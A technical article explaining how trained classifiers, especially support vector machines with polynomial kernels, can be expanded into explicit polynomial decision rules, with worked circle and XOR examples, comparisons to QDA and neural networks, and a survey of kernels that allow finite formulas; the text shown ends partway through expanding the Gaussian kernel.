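# Writing classifiers as explicit polynomial rules: kernel machines and neural networks

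## What does it mean to write out a classifier's decision rule?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might use a patient's blood measurements to classify them as "ill" or "healthy", or classify a loan application as "will repay" or "will default". In machine learning, a classifier is trained on examples whose class is already known. With two classes, most classifiers learn a decision function f that maps any input x to a number, and the sign of that number gives the predicted class. The inputs for which f(x) is zero make up the decision boundary.

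Writing out the decision rule means expressing f as a finite formula in the measured variables, such as age or blood pressure. A doctor or regulator can then calculate a prediction by hand, see how changing one variable would affect it, and compare the rule with what the field already knows. The difficulty depends on the classifier. A linear classifier is already an explicit rule once trained. Some support vector machines can be rewritten as exact polynomials with a little algebra. For most neural networks, no polynomial reproduces f, and the exact formula is too long to read.

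### Linear classifiers and the return to original units

The simplest decision function is a weighted sum:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the input variables, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant called the bias. Each weight is how much f changes when its variable increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. The decision boundary is a line for two variables, a plane for three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent, for more. Multiplying the weights and the bias by the same positive number changes f but not the predicted class, so only the ratios between them matter.

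Trained weights usually don't apply directly to the measured values, because practitioners tend to standardise the values first. They subtract each variable's mean mⱼ in the training data from its value xⱼ and divide by its standard deviation sⱼ, which gives zⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ. Many training methods penalise large weights, and a distance in kilometres needs a larger weight than the same distance in metres, so without standardisation it would be penalised more. Substituting the definition of zⱼ into the weighted sum converts the rule back to the measured values, with each weight wⱼ becoming wⱼ/sⱼ and the bias b becoming b − Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ/sⱼ.

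Suppose training returned f = 1.2 z₁ − 0.8 z₂ + 0.1, where the first variable has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the second has mean 20 and standard deviation 4. Then

f = 1.2 (x₁ − 50)/10 − 0.8 (x₂ − 20)/4 + 0.1

f = 0.12 x₁ − 6 − 0.2 x₂ + 4 + 0.1

f = 0.12 x₁ − 0.2 x₂ − 1.9

Both versions are the same function. For instance, both give 1.3 at x₁ = 60 and x₂ = 20. But the first variable has the larger weight in standardised units (1.2 against 0.8) and the smaller weight in original units (0.12 against 0.2). The weight 1.2 is the effect of one standard deviation, which is ten units, while 0.12 is the effect of one unit. A ranking of variables by coefficient size therefore depends on the units used.

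### Kernels and support vector machines

In many problems, a straight boundary can't separate the classes. Very low and very high body temperatures are both signs of illness, so no single threshold on temperature x separates the ill from the healthy. A weighted sum of x and x² can separate them. For example, f(x) = x² − 74x + 1368 is negative between 36 and 38 degrees and positive outside that range. This function is curved in x but linear in the pair (x, x²). The mapping from x to (x, x²) is a feature map, usually written φ, and the space of the new coordinates is the feature space.

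Feature maps get large quickly. One that Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, work through sends x to all ordered products of p of its variables. For 100 variables and p = 5 that makes ten billion coordinates. Fortunately, a training method that only ever uses inner products between mapped points has no need to compute them, because the inner product equals a simple function of the original inputs:

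K(x, z) = (x·z)ᵖ = φ(x)·φ(z)

From here on, z is a second input, not a standardised one. If p = 2, x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the inner product x·z is 5, and its square is 25. The ordered products are (1, 2, 2, 4) for x and (9, 3, 3, 1) for z, and their inner product is also 9 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 25. A function K that equals an inner product in some feature space is a kernel, and computing K in place of φ is the kernel trick. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the trick also works for feature spaces with infinitely many dimensions, where listing all the coordinates is impossible.

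The support vector machine (SVM) is the best-known classifier built on this idea. Among the hyperplanes in feature space that separate the two classes, training picks the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training points. The usual "soft-margin" version tolerates some points inside the margin or on the wrong side, at a price that a constant C sets. The trained classifier has the form

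f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where xᵢ is the i-th training point (a whole list of measurements, not a single variable), yᵢ is its class, +1 or −1, and αᵢ is the weight that training gives it. These weights are the dual coefficients. They lie between 0 and C, and the products αᵢyᵢ add up to zero over the training set, as Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026), in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*, set out. Often many of them are exactly 0, and the points with non-zero weights are the support vectors.

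The weight vector that solves the training problem is always a weighted sum of the mapped training points φ(xᵢ), a result known as the representer theorem. Any part of the vector perpendicular to all the mapped points would add to its length, which the training problem penalises, without changing f at any training point, so the best solution has no such part.

All the numbers in the SVM's formula are available once training ends, but a reader learns very little from it because its terms refer to training points rather than variables. In a medical SVM with 300 support vectors, the formula compares a new patient with 300 patients from the training data. To see how higher blood pressure changes the result, a reader has to recompute all 300 comparisons. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues call the kernel form largely a black box "with respect to the original coordinates", which seems right.

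Even a tiny case can mislead. Take two training points, u = (3, 1) in class +1 and v = (1, 1) in class −1, with the linear kernel K(x, z) = x·z. If C is at least ½, training gives both points a dual coefficient of ½ and sets b to −2:

f(x) = ½ K(u, x) − ½ K(v, x) − 2

f(x) = ½ (3x₁ + x₂) − ½ (x₁ + x₂) − 2 = x₁ − 2

The variable x₂ appears in both kernel terms, and only multiplying them out shows that it has no effect on the rule. With a linear kernel, the sum always reduces in this way to one weight vector, w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and with a polynomial kernel it can be reduced similarly to a longer list of terms.

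### Neural networks

A neural network computes its number by a different route, alternating weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function σ. With two hidden layers the equation is

f(x) = w₃ · σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, w₃ is a single list of weights, the b's are biases, and σ acts on each sum separately. A common choice is σ(t) = max(0, t), the rectified linear unit or ReLU. Without σ the three weighted sums would multiply out into one linear function. So σ is the source of everything a network can do beyond a linear classifier, and of the trouble in writing it out.

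This equation has an advantage over the SVM's in that it contains the input variables and no training points. Strictly speaking, it is already a finite formula in x. But a modest network with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units each has 11,301 weights and biases, nearly all of them inside nested σ's, and hardly any single weight has a meaning that can be stated in terms of a variable. Anyone with the code can inspect the whole model, but Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, compare making sense of it to predicting a pseudo-random number generator, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice.

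### What "interpretable" has meant

Researchers have mostly discussed this gap between having a formula and understanding it as a problem of interpretability, a word that has never had a settled meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether it provably converges to a unique solution.

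The two-variable rule above is easy to simulate, but a linear rule with 5,000 weights is not, even though both belong to the same family. Lipton concluded that neither linear models nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by his three senses, and lists symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit given data, among the methods that aim at simulatability.

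*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition is loose, but the paper also proposes ways to measure interpretability. In one proposed experiment, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that being able to make such predictions is "essential (but not enough)". It also requires the model to be of a type that its user can reason about, so the same cubic polynomial might be interpretable to a statistician but not to the patient whose case it decides.

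The most useful current definition of interpretability for formulas is probably the one Gambhir and colleagues adopt, because it separates interpretability from explainability. They define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to connect those workings with existing knowledge of the subject. Their examples include the formulas astronomers use for the density of dark matter around galaxies. These are simple functions with a few parameters, often calibrated to simulations. Astronomers understand how each parameter shapes the curve but can't fully explain why the curve has that shape. A classifier's rule can easily be interpretable but not fully explainable in the same way.

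### Four properties of a formula

Lipton advised anyone claiming interpretability to choose a specific definition first. For a formula taken from a classifier, it helps to drop the word "interpretability" and check four properties separately.

A formula is exact if it gives the same value as the trained decision function at every input, apart from rounding. We can check this with algebra. A formula is short if a person can take it in, which depends roughly on how many terms it has and how many variables are in each. It is stable if retraining the classifier on a fresh sample, or with a slightly different set-up, produces about the same formula. Finally, a formula may be true of the process that produced the data rather than of a pattern that merely accompanies it, but showing this requires evidence from outside the classifier, such as an experiment.

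None of these implies another. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues work with a kind of SVM whose decision function has an exact polynomial expansion. They note that with six variables, and powers up to the fifth in each, the expansion has 46,656 coefficients. It is exact but far too long to be useful to a reader. Keeping only the ten largest terms would make it short but no longer exact.

A formula can be exact and short and still depend on choices that have little to do with what it models. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Presumably those groups get the vaccine more often and are also more at risk, so leaving out those inputs makes the vaccine look harmful. Both versions of the model are easy to read. Test accuracy is also a poor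 way to detect this dependence. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues constructed four classification problems on which SVMs performed equally well with very different internal structures, so a good score is little evidence of which terms produced it.

Truth is the hardest of the four to get, and the one people most readily assume they have. Lipton retells a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015, in which a model that predicted death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But it would be wrong to conclude that asthma itself lowers the risk, and using the model to decide who needs urgent care would have been dangerous. Retraining on more records from the same hospitals would very likely have produced the same result, so testing for stability would not have exposed the problem.

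A formula can also be short and true without exactly describing a classifier. Someone who knew the real law behind a data set could write down such a formula, but a classifier trained on noisy examples of that law would have a slightly different boundary, and its predictions would follow that boundary even where it is wrong.

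## How does a trained polynomial-kernel classifier become a formula?

A trained SVM with a polynomial kernel is already a polynomial in the input variables. Multiplying out the brackets in its kernel form and collecting like terms gives the explicit rule without retraining or approximation.

### Multiplying out the quadratic kernel

The usual polynomial kernel of degree 2 is K(x, z) = (x·z + r)², where r is a constant, zero or greater, that the user chooses before training. Squaring the bracket gives three parts:

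(x·z + r)² = (x·z)² + 2r x·z + r²

In the SVM's sum, each support vector xᵢ takes the place of z, and all three parts carry the weight αᵢyᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ (xᵢ·x)² + 2r Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ (xᵢ·x) + r² Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ + b

The r² part vanishes, because the products αᵢyᵢ add up to zero in a trained SVM. The middle part is 2r w·x, where w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ is the same expression as the weight vector of a linear SVM. For the squared part, write xᵢⱼ for the value of variable j at support vector i. Then (xᵢ·x)² is the sum of xᵢⱼxᵢₖxⱼxₖ over all pairs of variables j and k. The products xᵢⱼxᵢₖ form a square table, written xᵢxᵢᵀ, and the weighted sum of these tables is a matrix B = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. So

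f(x) = xᵀBx + 2r w·x + b

where xᵀBx means the sum of Bⱼₖxⱼxₖ over all j and k. The support vectors now enter only through B and w, which are plain numbers once training ends. The coefficient of xⱼ² is Bⱼⱼ, and the coefficient of xⱼ is 2rwⱼ. For two different variables, the coefficient of xⱼxₖ is 2Bⱼₖ, because the pair occurs twice in the sum, once in each order.

The choice of r also affects which terms can appear. *Entanglement Classification via Witness Operators generated by Support Vector Machine* (2023), a quantum physics paper, notes that a polynomial kernel with a constant allows every term up to its degree, while one without a constant allows only terms of exactly that degree. Scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, sets r to 0 by default, so a quadratic rule with no linear terms may reflect that setting rather than the data.

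### The formula for any degree

The general polynomial kernel is K(x, z) = (γ x·z + r)ᵈ, with degree d and a positive scale factor γ. Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, expand it inside the SVM's sum with the multinomial theorem, the general rule for multiplying out a power of a sum. Take a monomial x₁^k₁ x₂^k₂ ⋯ xₙ^kₙ whose powers add up to m, where m is at most d. Collecting everything that multiplies it gives the coefficient

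c = [d! / (k₁! k₂! ⋯ kₙ! (d − m)!)] · γᵐ · rᵈ⁻ᵐ · Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ xᵢ₁^k₁ xᵢ₂^k₂ ⋯ xᵢₙ^kₙ

The fraction counts the ways to get this monomial when multiplying out d identical brackets. The sum at the end adds up the monomial's values at the support vectors, weighted by αᵢyᵢ. For a cubic kernel with γ = r = 1, the fraction is 3!/(2! 1! 0!) = 3 for x₁²x₂ and 3!/(1! 1! 1!) = 6 for x₁x₂. Setting d = 2 and γ = 1 gives the quadratic formula above.

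Classifiers trained with different values of γ, r and C may be the same polynomial. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *Training and Testing Low-degree Polynomial Data Mappings via Linear SVM*, prove that any kernel with positive r gives the same model as one with r = 1, if γ is divided by r and C is multiplied by rᵈ.

The whole conversion takes seven steps:

1. Read the support vectors, the products αᵢyᵢ, the bias b and the kernel's d, γ and r from the trained model. Scikit-learn stores the products αᵢyᵢ directly, under the name "dual_coef_".
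2. List every monomial of degree 1 to d in the input variables.
3. Evaluate each monomial at each support vector, multiply by αᵢyᵢ and add up over the support vectors.
4. Multiply each sum by its counting fraction and by γᵐrᵈ⁻ᵐ.
5. Add the bias b as the constant term.
6. If the training inputs were standardised, substitute zⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ and collect terms again.
7. Compute f at a few inputs from both the polynomial and the kernel form. The two should agree up to rounding.

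For a linear rule, step 6 only rescaled the weights and shifted the bias, but here it can also introduce new terms. A product such as z₁z₂ becomes (x₁x₂ − m₂x₁ − m₁x₂ + m₁m₂)/(s₁s₂), so a pure interaction in standardised units produces linear terms and a constant in the original units. The function stays the same, but a variable with no linear term in one version can have a large one in the other.

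### A circle, worked in full

A small example has eight training points in the plane. Class −1 consists of (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), and class +1 consists of (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Class +1 surrounds class −1, so no straight line separates them. With the kernel (x·z + 1)² and any C above 1/9, setting all eight dual coefficients to 1/9 solves the training problem.

The points come in opposite pairs, which makes the kernel terms easy to add:

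(2x₁ + 1)² + (−2x₁ + 1)² = 8x₁² + 2 for (±2, 0)

(x₁ + 1)² + (−x₁ + 1)² = 2x₁² + 2 for (±1, 0)

The other four points give the same expressions in x₂. Adding the class +1 terms, subtracting the class −1 terms and multiplying by 1/9 gives

f(x) = (1/9)(8x₁² + 2 + 8x₂² + 2 − 2x₁² − 2 − 2x₂² − 2) + b

f(x) = (2/3)(x₁² + x₂²) + b

KTH's *Lecture 10*, from a course at the Stockholm technical university, includes the rule for finding b: at any support vector whose dual coefficient lies strictly between 0 and C, f must equal that point's class. At (2, 0) this means 8/3 + b = 1, so b = −5/3 and

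f(x) = (2/3)(x₁² + x₂²) − 5/3

The matrix formula gives the same result. B₁₁ and B₂₂ are both (1/9)(4 + 4 − 1 − 1) = 2/3. B₁₂ is zero because every point lies on an axis, and w is zero because opposite points cancel. The new f equals −1 at the four inner points and +1 at the four outer points. Since the dual coefficients are also positive and their signed sum is zero, the solution has the widest margin.

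The boundary is the circle x₁² + x₂² = 2.5, with a radius of about 1.58. The SVM measures its margin in the feature space, so it puts the boundary halfway between the two classes' squared distances from the origin, 1 and 4. Someone drawing the circle by eye would probably choose a radius of 1.5, halfway between the classes.

In this example, eight kernel comparisons simplify to two squared terms and a constant. When C is large enough, other dual coefficients also solve the training problem, including a set that gives (0, 1) and (0, −1) no weight, but they all give the same f once the kernels are multiplied out.

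### XOR and the trap in the scaled features

Exclusive or (XOR) is a standard example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve. With inputs of ±1, the class is −1 when the two signs agree, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and +1 when they differ, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With the same kernel, training gives all four points a dual coefficient of 1/8 (provided C is at least that large) and a bias of 0:

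f(x) = (1/8)[2(x₁ − x₂)² + 2 − 2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2] = −x₁x₂

The rule is a single monomial with coefficient −1. But someone who inspects the weights in the feature space will find a different number there. The kernel (x·z + 1)² corresponds to six features:

φ(x) = (1, √2 x₁, √2 x₂, x₁², x₂², √2 x₁x₂)

Some features carry a factor of √2 because squaring the bracket produces each cross term twice, and √2 · √2 = 2. An exercise solution from Wiley-VCH tabulates these features for XOR. The last feature is √2 when the two inputs have the same sign and −√2 when they differ. The SVM gives it a weight of (1/8)(−4√2) = −√2/2 ≈ −0.71. Multiplying this weight by the feature's scaling factor, √2, gives the monomial's coefficient, −1.

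The matrix B contains a third number for the same interaction, B₁₂ = −½, which must be doubled to get the coefficient. All three numbers correctly describe the same classifier, but only −1 belongs in the written-out formula. Ranking terms by weight can also give a different order from ranking them by coefficient. With weights of 0.8 on x₁² and 0.7 on √2 x₁x₂, the square has the larger weight, but x₁x₂ has the larger coefficient, 0.99 compared with 0.8.

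### Coefficients as moments of the support vectors

Vinge and McKelvey (2019), in *Understanding Support Vector Machines with Polynomial Kernels*, give the coefficients a statistical reading. Splitting B by class turns it into a difference:

B = Σ₍class +1₎ αᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ − Σ₍class −1₎ αᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

Each half is a weighted sum of products of variables, much like a table of correlations for that class, except that it uses only the support vectors and doesn't subtract the means. A large positive B₁₂ means that x₁ and x₂ tend to have the same sign among the heavily weighted support vectors of class +1, more so than among those of class −1. Such sums are called moments. Cubic coefficients correspond to coskewness, which describes joint asymmetry, and quartic ones to cokurtosis, which describes joint extremes. Vinge and McKelvey note that these moments are neither centred nor standardised, so the coefficients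 depend on the variables' units.

They compare the result with quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), an older classifier that also has a quadratic decision function. QDA assumes that each class follows a normal distribution. It estimates each class's mean and covariance matrix, which records how the variables vary together around their means, and then compares how likely the input is under the two distributions. If S₊ and S₋ are the two covariance matrices, the quadratic part of its rule has the matrix

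B = ½(S₋⁻¹ − S₊⁻¹)

QDA inverts its matrices and subtracts them in the opposite order, and these two differences partly cancel. If class +1 is more spread out in some direction, its covariance is larger and its inverse is smaller, so both methods give that direction a positive coefficient.

In the circle example, QDA and the SVM give nearly the same boundary. The covariance matrix of the outer points has 8/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and that of the inner points has 2/3 on the diagonal. If both classes are equally common, QDA's rule is 0.5625(x₁² + x₂²) − 1.386, whose boundary is a circle of squared radius 2.46, compared with 2.5 for the SVM. The radii are this close partly by luck. Another common way to estimate covariance divides by the number of points instead of one less, which would reduce QDA's squared radius to 1.85 without changing the boundary's shape or the rule's signs.

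QDA fails on XOR because both points of class −1 lie on one line, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. Vinge and McKelvey give the general condition that QDA needs at least one more sample per class than there are variables, while the SVM needs only some support vectors in each class.

They also suggest that the SVM is in effect building a sparse model of each class's distribution, similar to a normal distribution. This is too strong for most data sets. Every point in the circle example is a support vector, but usually only the points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it are. The moments of the support vectors then describe the region where the classes meet, and a typical member of either class may look quite different.

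### Checking the published equations

For the kernel (x·z + r)², Vinge and McKelvey list coefficients that differ from the expansion above. Their equation 10 multiplies every off-diagonal entry of B by √2, and their equation 11 gives the linear coefficients as √(2r) w instead of 2r w. They present both equations as the solution converted back to the original space.

XOR shows that this can't be right. Multiplying B₁₂ = −½ by √2 gives −0.71, which would make xᵀBx equal to −1.41 x₁x₂, but the trained classifier is −x₁x₂. The value −0.71 is instead the weight on the scaled feature √2 x₁x₂. Likewise, √(2r) wⱼ is the weight on the scaled feature √(2r) xⱼ. Both equations appear to give weights on the scaled features, and multiplying by the scaling factor once more would turn these into coefficients on the original terms x₁x₂ and xⱼ.

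This diagnosis is supported by the same paper's treatment of a simpler feature map, which comes first. That map consists of the variables and all ordered products of two variables, and its kernel is (x·z)² + x·z. For this kernel, the paper correctly gives B without a √2. At r = ½ the usual kernel equals this simpler one plus ¼. Adding a constant to a kernel doesn't change the trained classifier, because the products αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. The two kernels therefore produce the same polynomial, so B can't have a √2 for only one of them.

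The error affects one of the paper's conclusions. The paper's formula for the margin counts the scaled cross terms twice, and for XOR it gives 1 when the distance from each point to the boundary in the feature space is 1.41. So the claim that the usual kernel gives extra importance to cross terms doesn't hold, but r does set the balance between linear and quadratic terms. A linear term with coefficient L adds L²/(2r) to the squared length that training penalises, so a larger r reduces the penalty on linear terms.

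### Software for the expansion

The steps above take a few dozen lines of code, and at least two packages already do them. The PyPI documentation for *ExplainPolySVM*, a Python package, describes a module named ExPSVM that accepts a trained scikit-learn SVM or the same numbers entered by hand. The module keeps one copy of each monomial, whereas the raw expansion has up to d! copies, one for each order of the variables. Users can then rank the monomials by importance and keep, for example, the top ten or enough to make up 99% of the total importance. The package handles two-class problems and regression, but not yet multiclass classification.

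The method for expanding a trained polynomial-kernel classifier into a formula comes from Vinge, Byttner and Lundström (2025), in *Expanding Polynomial Kernels for Global and Local Explanations of Support Vector Machines*. They contrast it with tools that work on any model, such as SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the input variables. Measuring interactions with such tools takes so much computation that analysts often stop at pairs of variables. The expansion gives interactions of every order exactly, because the coefficients are already in the model.

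One of the package's examples is a quadratic SVM that reached 97.3% accuracy on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 30 input variables. When the developer expanded it, the linear terms of 29 variables ranked above all the quadratic terms, which suggested that a linear classifier might have been enough. For one patient, the developer also compared the terms with SHAP's values and found them similar in sign and size. Such agreement is expected when a rule is nearly linear, so the example is a weak test of how the two methods compare when interactions matter.

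Van Belle and colleagues wrote an R package for clinicians. It groups the expanded terms into contributions from single variables, drawn as colour bars, and contributions from pairs, drawn as coloured squares, so that a doctor can look up a patient's values and add the points. The plot is exact for kernels of degree 1 or 2. At higher degrees, with three or more inputs, some terms involve three or more variables, and the plot cannot show them.

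XOR is a convenient test for any such tool. The coefficient of x₁x₂ should be −1. If the software gives −0.71 or −0.5, it is reporting something other than the monomial's coefficient.

### Expansion for faster prediction

Many of the people who first expanded polynomial kernels wanted faster classifiers and had little interest in reading the resulting formula. The kernel form needs more multiplications as the number of support vectors grows, while the expanded form needs one per monomial. With 10 variables, 300 support vectors and degree 2, the inner products take about 3,000 multiplications, compared with fewer than 70 for the polynomial.

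The savings matter most in language processing, where SVMs often have more than 10,000 support vectors. Inputs are mostly binary features, such as whether the next word is "dog", and only a few are active at once. *splitSVM* (Goldberg and Elhadad, 2008) describes earlier work by Isozaki and Kazawa, who expanded quadratic SVMs for recognising names in text. Some of the expanded models classified 224 times faster, but they took over 80 times as long to load, because every rare word adds many possible pairs. Kudo and Matsumoto later dropped most of the pairs, which made the result an approximation.

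Goldberg and Elhadad developed an exact method that needs less memory than a full expansion. They divide the features into common and rare, so that the inner product of an input and a support vector splits into a common part and a rare part. Squaring the sum gives one group of terms with only common features and another with at least one rare feature. They expand the first group into a polynomial, which stays small because few features are common. For the second group they keep the kernel form and use an index to find the few support vectors that share a rare feature with the input. In MaltParser, a program that analyses sentence structure, this reduced the time for 3,762 sentences from 2,166 seconds to 70, while memory use rose from 240 to 750 megabytes. The output did not change, because the decision function was the same. However, the result is not a fully explicit rule, because part of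 it still refers to support vectors.

### Training directly on the monomials

A polynomial classifier can also be trained without a kernel, by computing all the monomials up to the chosen degree for each training point and training a linear SVM on them. The SVM's weights are the polynomial's coefficients, so no conversion is needed. Chang and colleagues studied this approach for degree 2 and found it much faster than kernel training on large data sets. On a set of 57,848 training documents, it took 60 seconds instead of 1,220. On another set with 464,810 points, it took about an hour and a half, while kernel training had not finished after about three and a half days.

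Training on monomials also removes the need for the √2 factors, which exist only to make the kernel a simple expression. Leaving them out changes the classifier slightly. With the kernel (x·z + 1)², a coefficient c on x₁x₂ adds c²/2 to the squared length that training penalises. With plain monomials it adds c², so the coefficients of cross terms tend to be smaller.

In at least one large application, the change did not reduce accuracy. Chang and colleagues trained a sentence parser on plain monomials, and it found the correct grammatical head for 91.71% of words, against 91.67% with the quadratic kernel. Training took under four minutes instead of more than three hours, and parsing was 103 times faster. The training times are not strictly comparable because the two programs handled multiple classes differently, but they argued that using the same scheme for both would not have closed the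 gap. The largest of the parser's 125 sub-problems had over a billion possible monomials, of which about 1.4 million received a non-zero weight.

For anyone who wants to read the rule, the main advantage of direct training is that it allows a choice of penalty. Kernel training relies on penalising the squared length of the weight vector, which makes weights small but rarely exactly zero. Direct training can instead penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty), which sets many of them to zero. Chang and colleagues tried both penalties on images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, with 752 pixel variables and 283,881 monomials. The squared penalty left 153,564 non-zero weights and gave a test accuracy of 99.29%, while the L1 penalty left about 650 and gave 99.50%.

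## Which kernels allow an exact formula?

A polynomial kernel can be written as an exact formula because it expands into finitely many terms, each the product of a factor that depends only on the input and a factor that depends only on the support vector. Several other kernels expand in the same way. The Gaussian kernel, a very common choice for SVMs, needs infinitely many such terms, so its classifiers have no exact polynomial form.

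### The finiteness criterion

Suppose that a kernel is a sum of M products of explicit functions:

K(x, z) = Σₘ gₘ(x) hₘ(z)

Putting each support vector in place of z and collecting everything that multiplies each gₘ gives

f(x) = Σₘ cₘ gₘ(x) + b, where cₘ = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ hₘ(xᵢ)

The kernel form of any SVM is finite because it has one term per support vector. If the kernel meets the criterion, like terms can also be collected, so the length of the formula depends on the kernel and not on the training data. The 2022 paper *Compressed Empirical Measures* shows that finite sums of this kind, with hₘ equal to gₘ and positive weights, are kernels, and that every finite-dimensional function space of the relevant type has such a kernel. A kernel therefore meets the criterion exactly when its feature space has finitely many dimensions.

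The formula is a polynomial only if every gₘ is one. *Kernel Methods and Measures for Classification with Transparency, Interpretability and Accuracy* (Carrington, 2018) proposes kernels for health care that treat each variable separately, with K(x, z) = Σⱼ φⱼ(xⱼ)φⱼ(zⱼ). If every φⱼ is the S-shaped function tanh, the classifier is a weighted sum of tanh(x₁), tanh(x₂) and so on, which is an exact, finite formula but not a polynomial.

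Carrington also scores common kernels on nine transparency criteria, one of which is a finite feature space. The linear kernel meets eight, the polynomial kernel four and the Gaussian kernel one. The polynomial kernel's feature space is finite, as Carrington states in the text of the thesis, but the scoring table lists it as infinite. Correcting this entry would raise the polynomial kernel's score to five out of nine, just above the 50% that Carrington requires of a transparent kernel.

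### Kernels that give polynomials

The table lists the main kernels that meet the criterion with polynomial terms. The last column counts the coefficients for ten input variables, leaving out the bias.

| Kernel | K(x, z) | Terms in the rule | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·z | single variables | 10 |
| Homogeneous polynomial, degree 3 | (x·z)³ | all monomials of degree exactly 3 | 220 |
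| Polynomial, degree 3 | (x·z + 1)³ | all monomials of degree 1 to 3 | 285 |
| ANOVA, order 3 | Σ xⱼzⱼxₖzₖxₗzₗ over all triples | products of three different variables | 120 |
| ANOVA, orders 1 to 3 | sum of the ANOVA kernels of orders 1, 2 and 3 | products of one to three different variables | 175 |
| All-subsets | Πⱼ (1 + xⱼzⱼ) | products of any number of different variables | 1,023 |
| Tensor product of cubic kernels | Πⱼ (1 + xⱼzⱼ)³ | monomials with each variable up to its cube | 1,048,575 |

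ANOVA stands for analysis of variance, a statistical method that attributes variation in data to single variables and their combinations. Blondel, Ishihata and colleagues (2016), in *Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines*, describe the difference from the homogeneous polynomial kernel as choosing variables without replacement instead of with it. The ANOVA kernel allows x₁x₂x₃ but not x₁²x₂. It is also cheap to compute. At order 2 it equals

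½ [(x·z)² − Σⱼ xⱼ²zⱼ²]

For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), this is ½(25 − 13) = 6, which matches x₁x₂z₁z₂. *Higher-Order Factorization Machines* (2016) introduces the version that combines several orders, and also uses the all-subsets kernel.

The ANOVA kernel works well on XOR. At order 2, training gives all four points a dual coefficient of ¼, and the rule is again −x₁x₂. The kernel fails on the circle because all eight training points lie on an axis, so x₁x₂ is zero at every one of them, every kernel term vanishes, and f is the constant b. Adding the order-1 terms doesn't help, because no straight line separates the classes. An ANOVA rule has no squared terms because the kernel excludes them, so their absence isn't evidence that the data contain no squared effects.

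### Additive and product kernels

The all-subsets kernel is a special case of Πⱼ (1 + kⱼ(xⱼ, zⱼ)), where each kⱼ is a kernel on one variable. *Hierarchical additive interaction modelling with Gaussian process prior and its efficient implementation* (2023) notes that this product expands into 2ⁿ terms for n variables: a constant, one term for each variable, one for each pair, and so on. Without the 1s, only the term containing all the variables remains. If each kⱼ is a polynomial, as in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (2018), the whole rule is a polynomial too.

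Keeping only the single-variable pieces gives an additive kernel, Σⱼ kⱼ(xⱼ, zⱼ). The classifier is then a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + b, with no interactions between variables. Each function can be plotted as a curve, so it is readable even when it has no finite polynomial form. A function of two variables needs a contour plot. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (2011) uses a kernel that covers every order of interaction, from single variables up to all of them, and learns from the data which orders matter. *Fast Evaluation of Additive Kernels* (2024) notes that when the single-variable kernels are Gaussian, the highest-order term is the ordinary Gaussian kernel.

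*ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis* (2011) shows that the pieces of a split kernel generally overlap, so a piece labelled as an interaction can also include single-variable effects. If x₂ averages 20, for example, then x₁x₂ = 20x₁ + x₁(x₂ − 20), which contains a large effect of x₁ alone. Choosing suitable one-variable kernels prevents this overlap. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) does this for regression, and in one of its examples two single-variable terms and one two-variable term explain over 99% of the variance.

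Analysts can also try to split the output this way after training. *Retrieving interpretability to support vector machine regression models in dynamic system identification* describes a method that splits the output of a trained SVM regression model into one contribution per input.

### Expanding the Gaussian kernel

The Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial basis function or RBF kernel, is K(x, z) = exp(−γ|x − z|²). It is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A large γ makes the kernel narrow, so each support vector affects only its neighbourhood, and a small γ makes it wide. Multiplying out the squared distance splits the kernel into three factors:

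exp(−γ|x − z|²) = exp(−γ|x|²) · exp(−γ|z|²) · exp(2γ x·z)

The first two factors each depend on one point only. The third is an exponential with a standard series, so

K(x, z) = exp(−γ|x|²) exp(−γ|z|²) Σₖ (2γ x·z)ᵏ / k!, with k = 0, 1, 2, …

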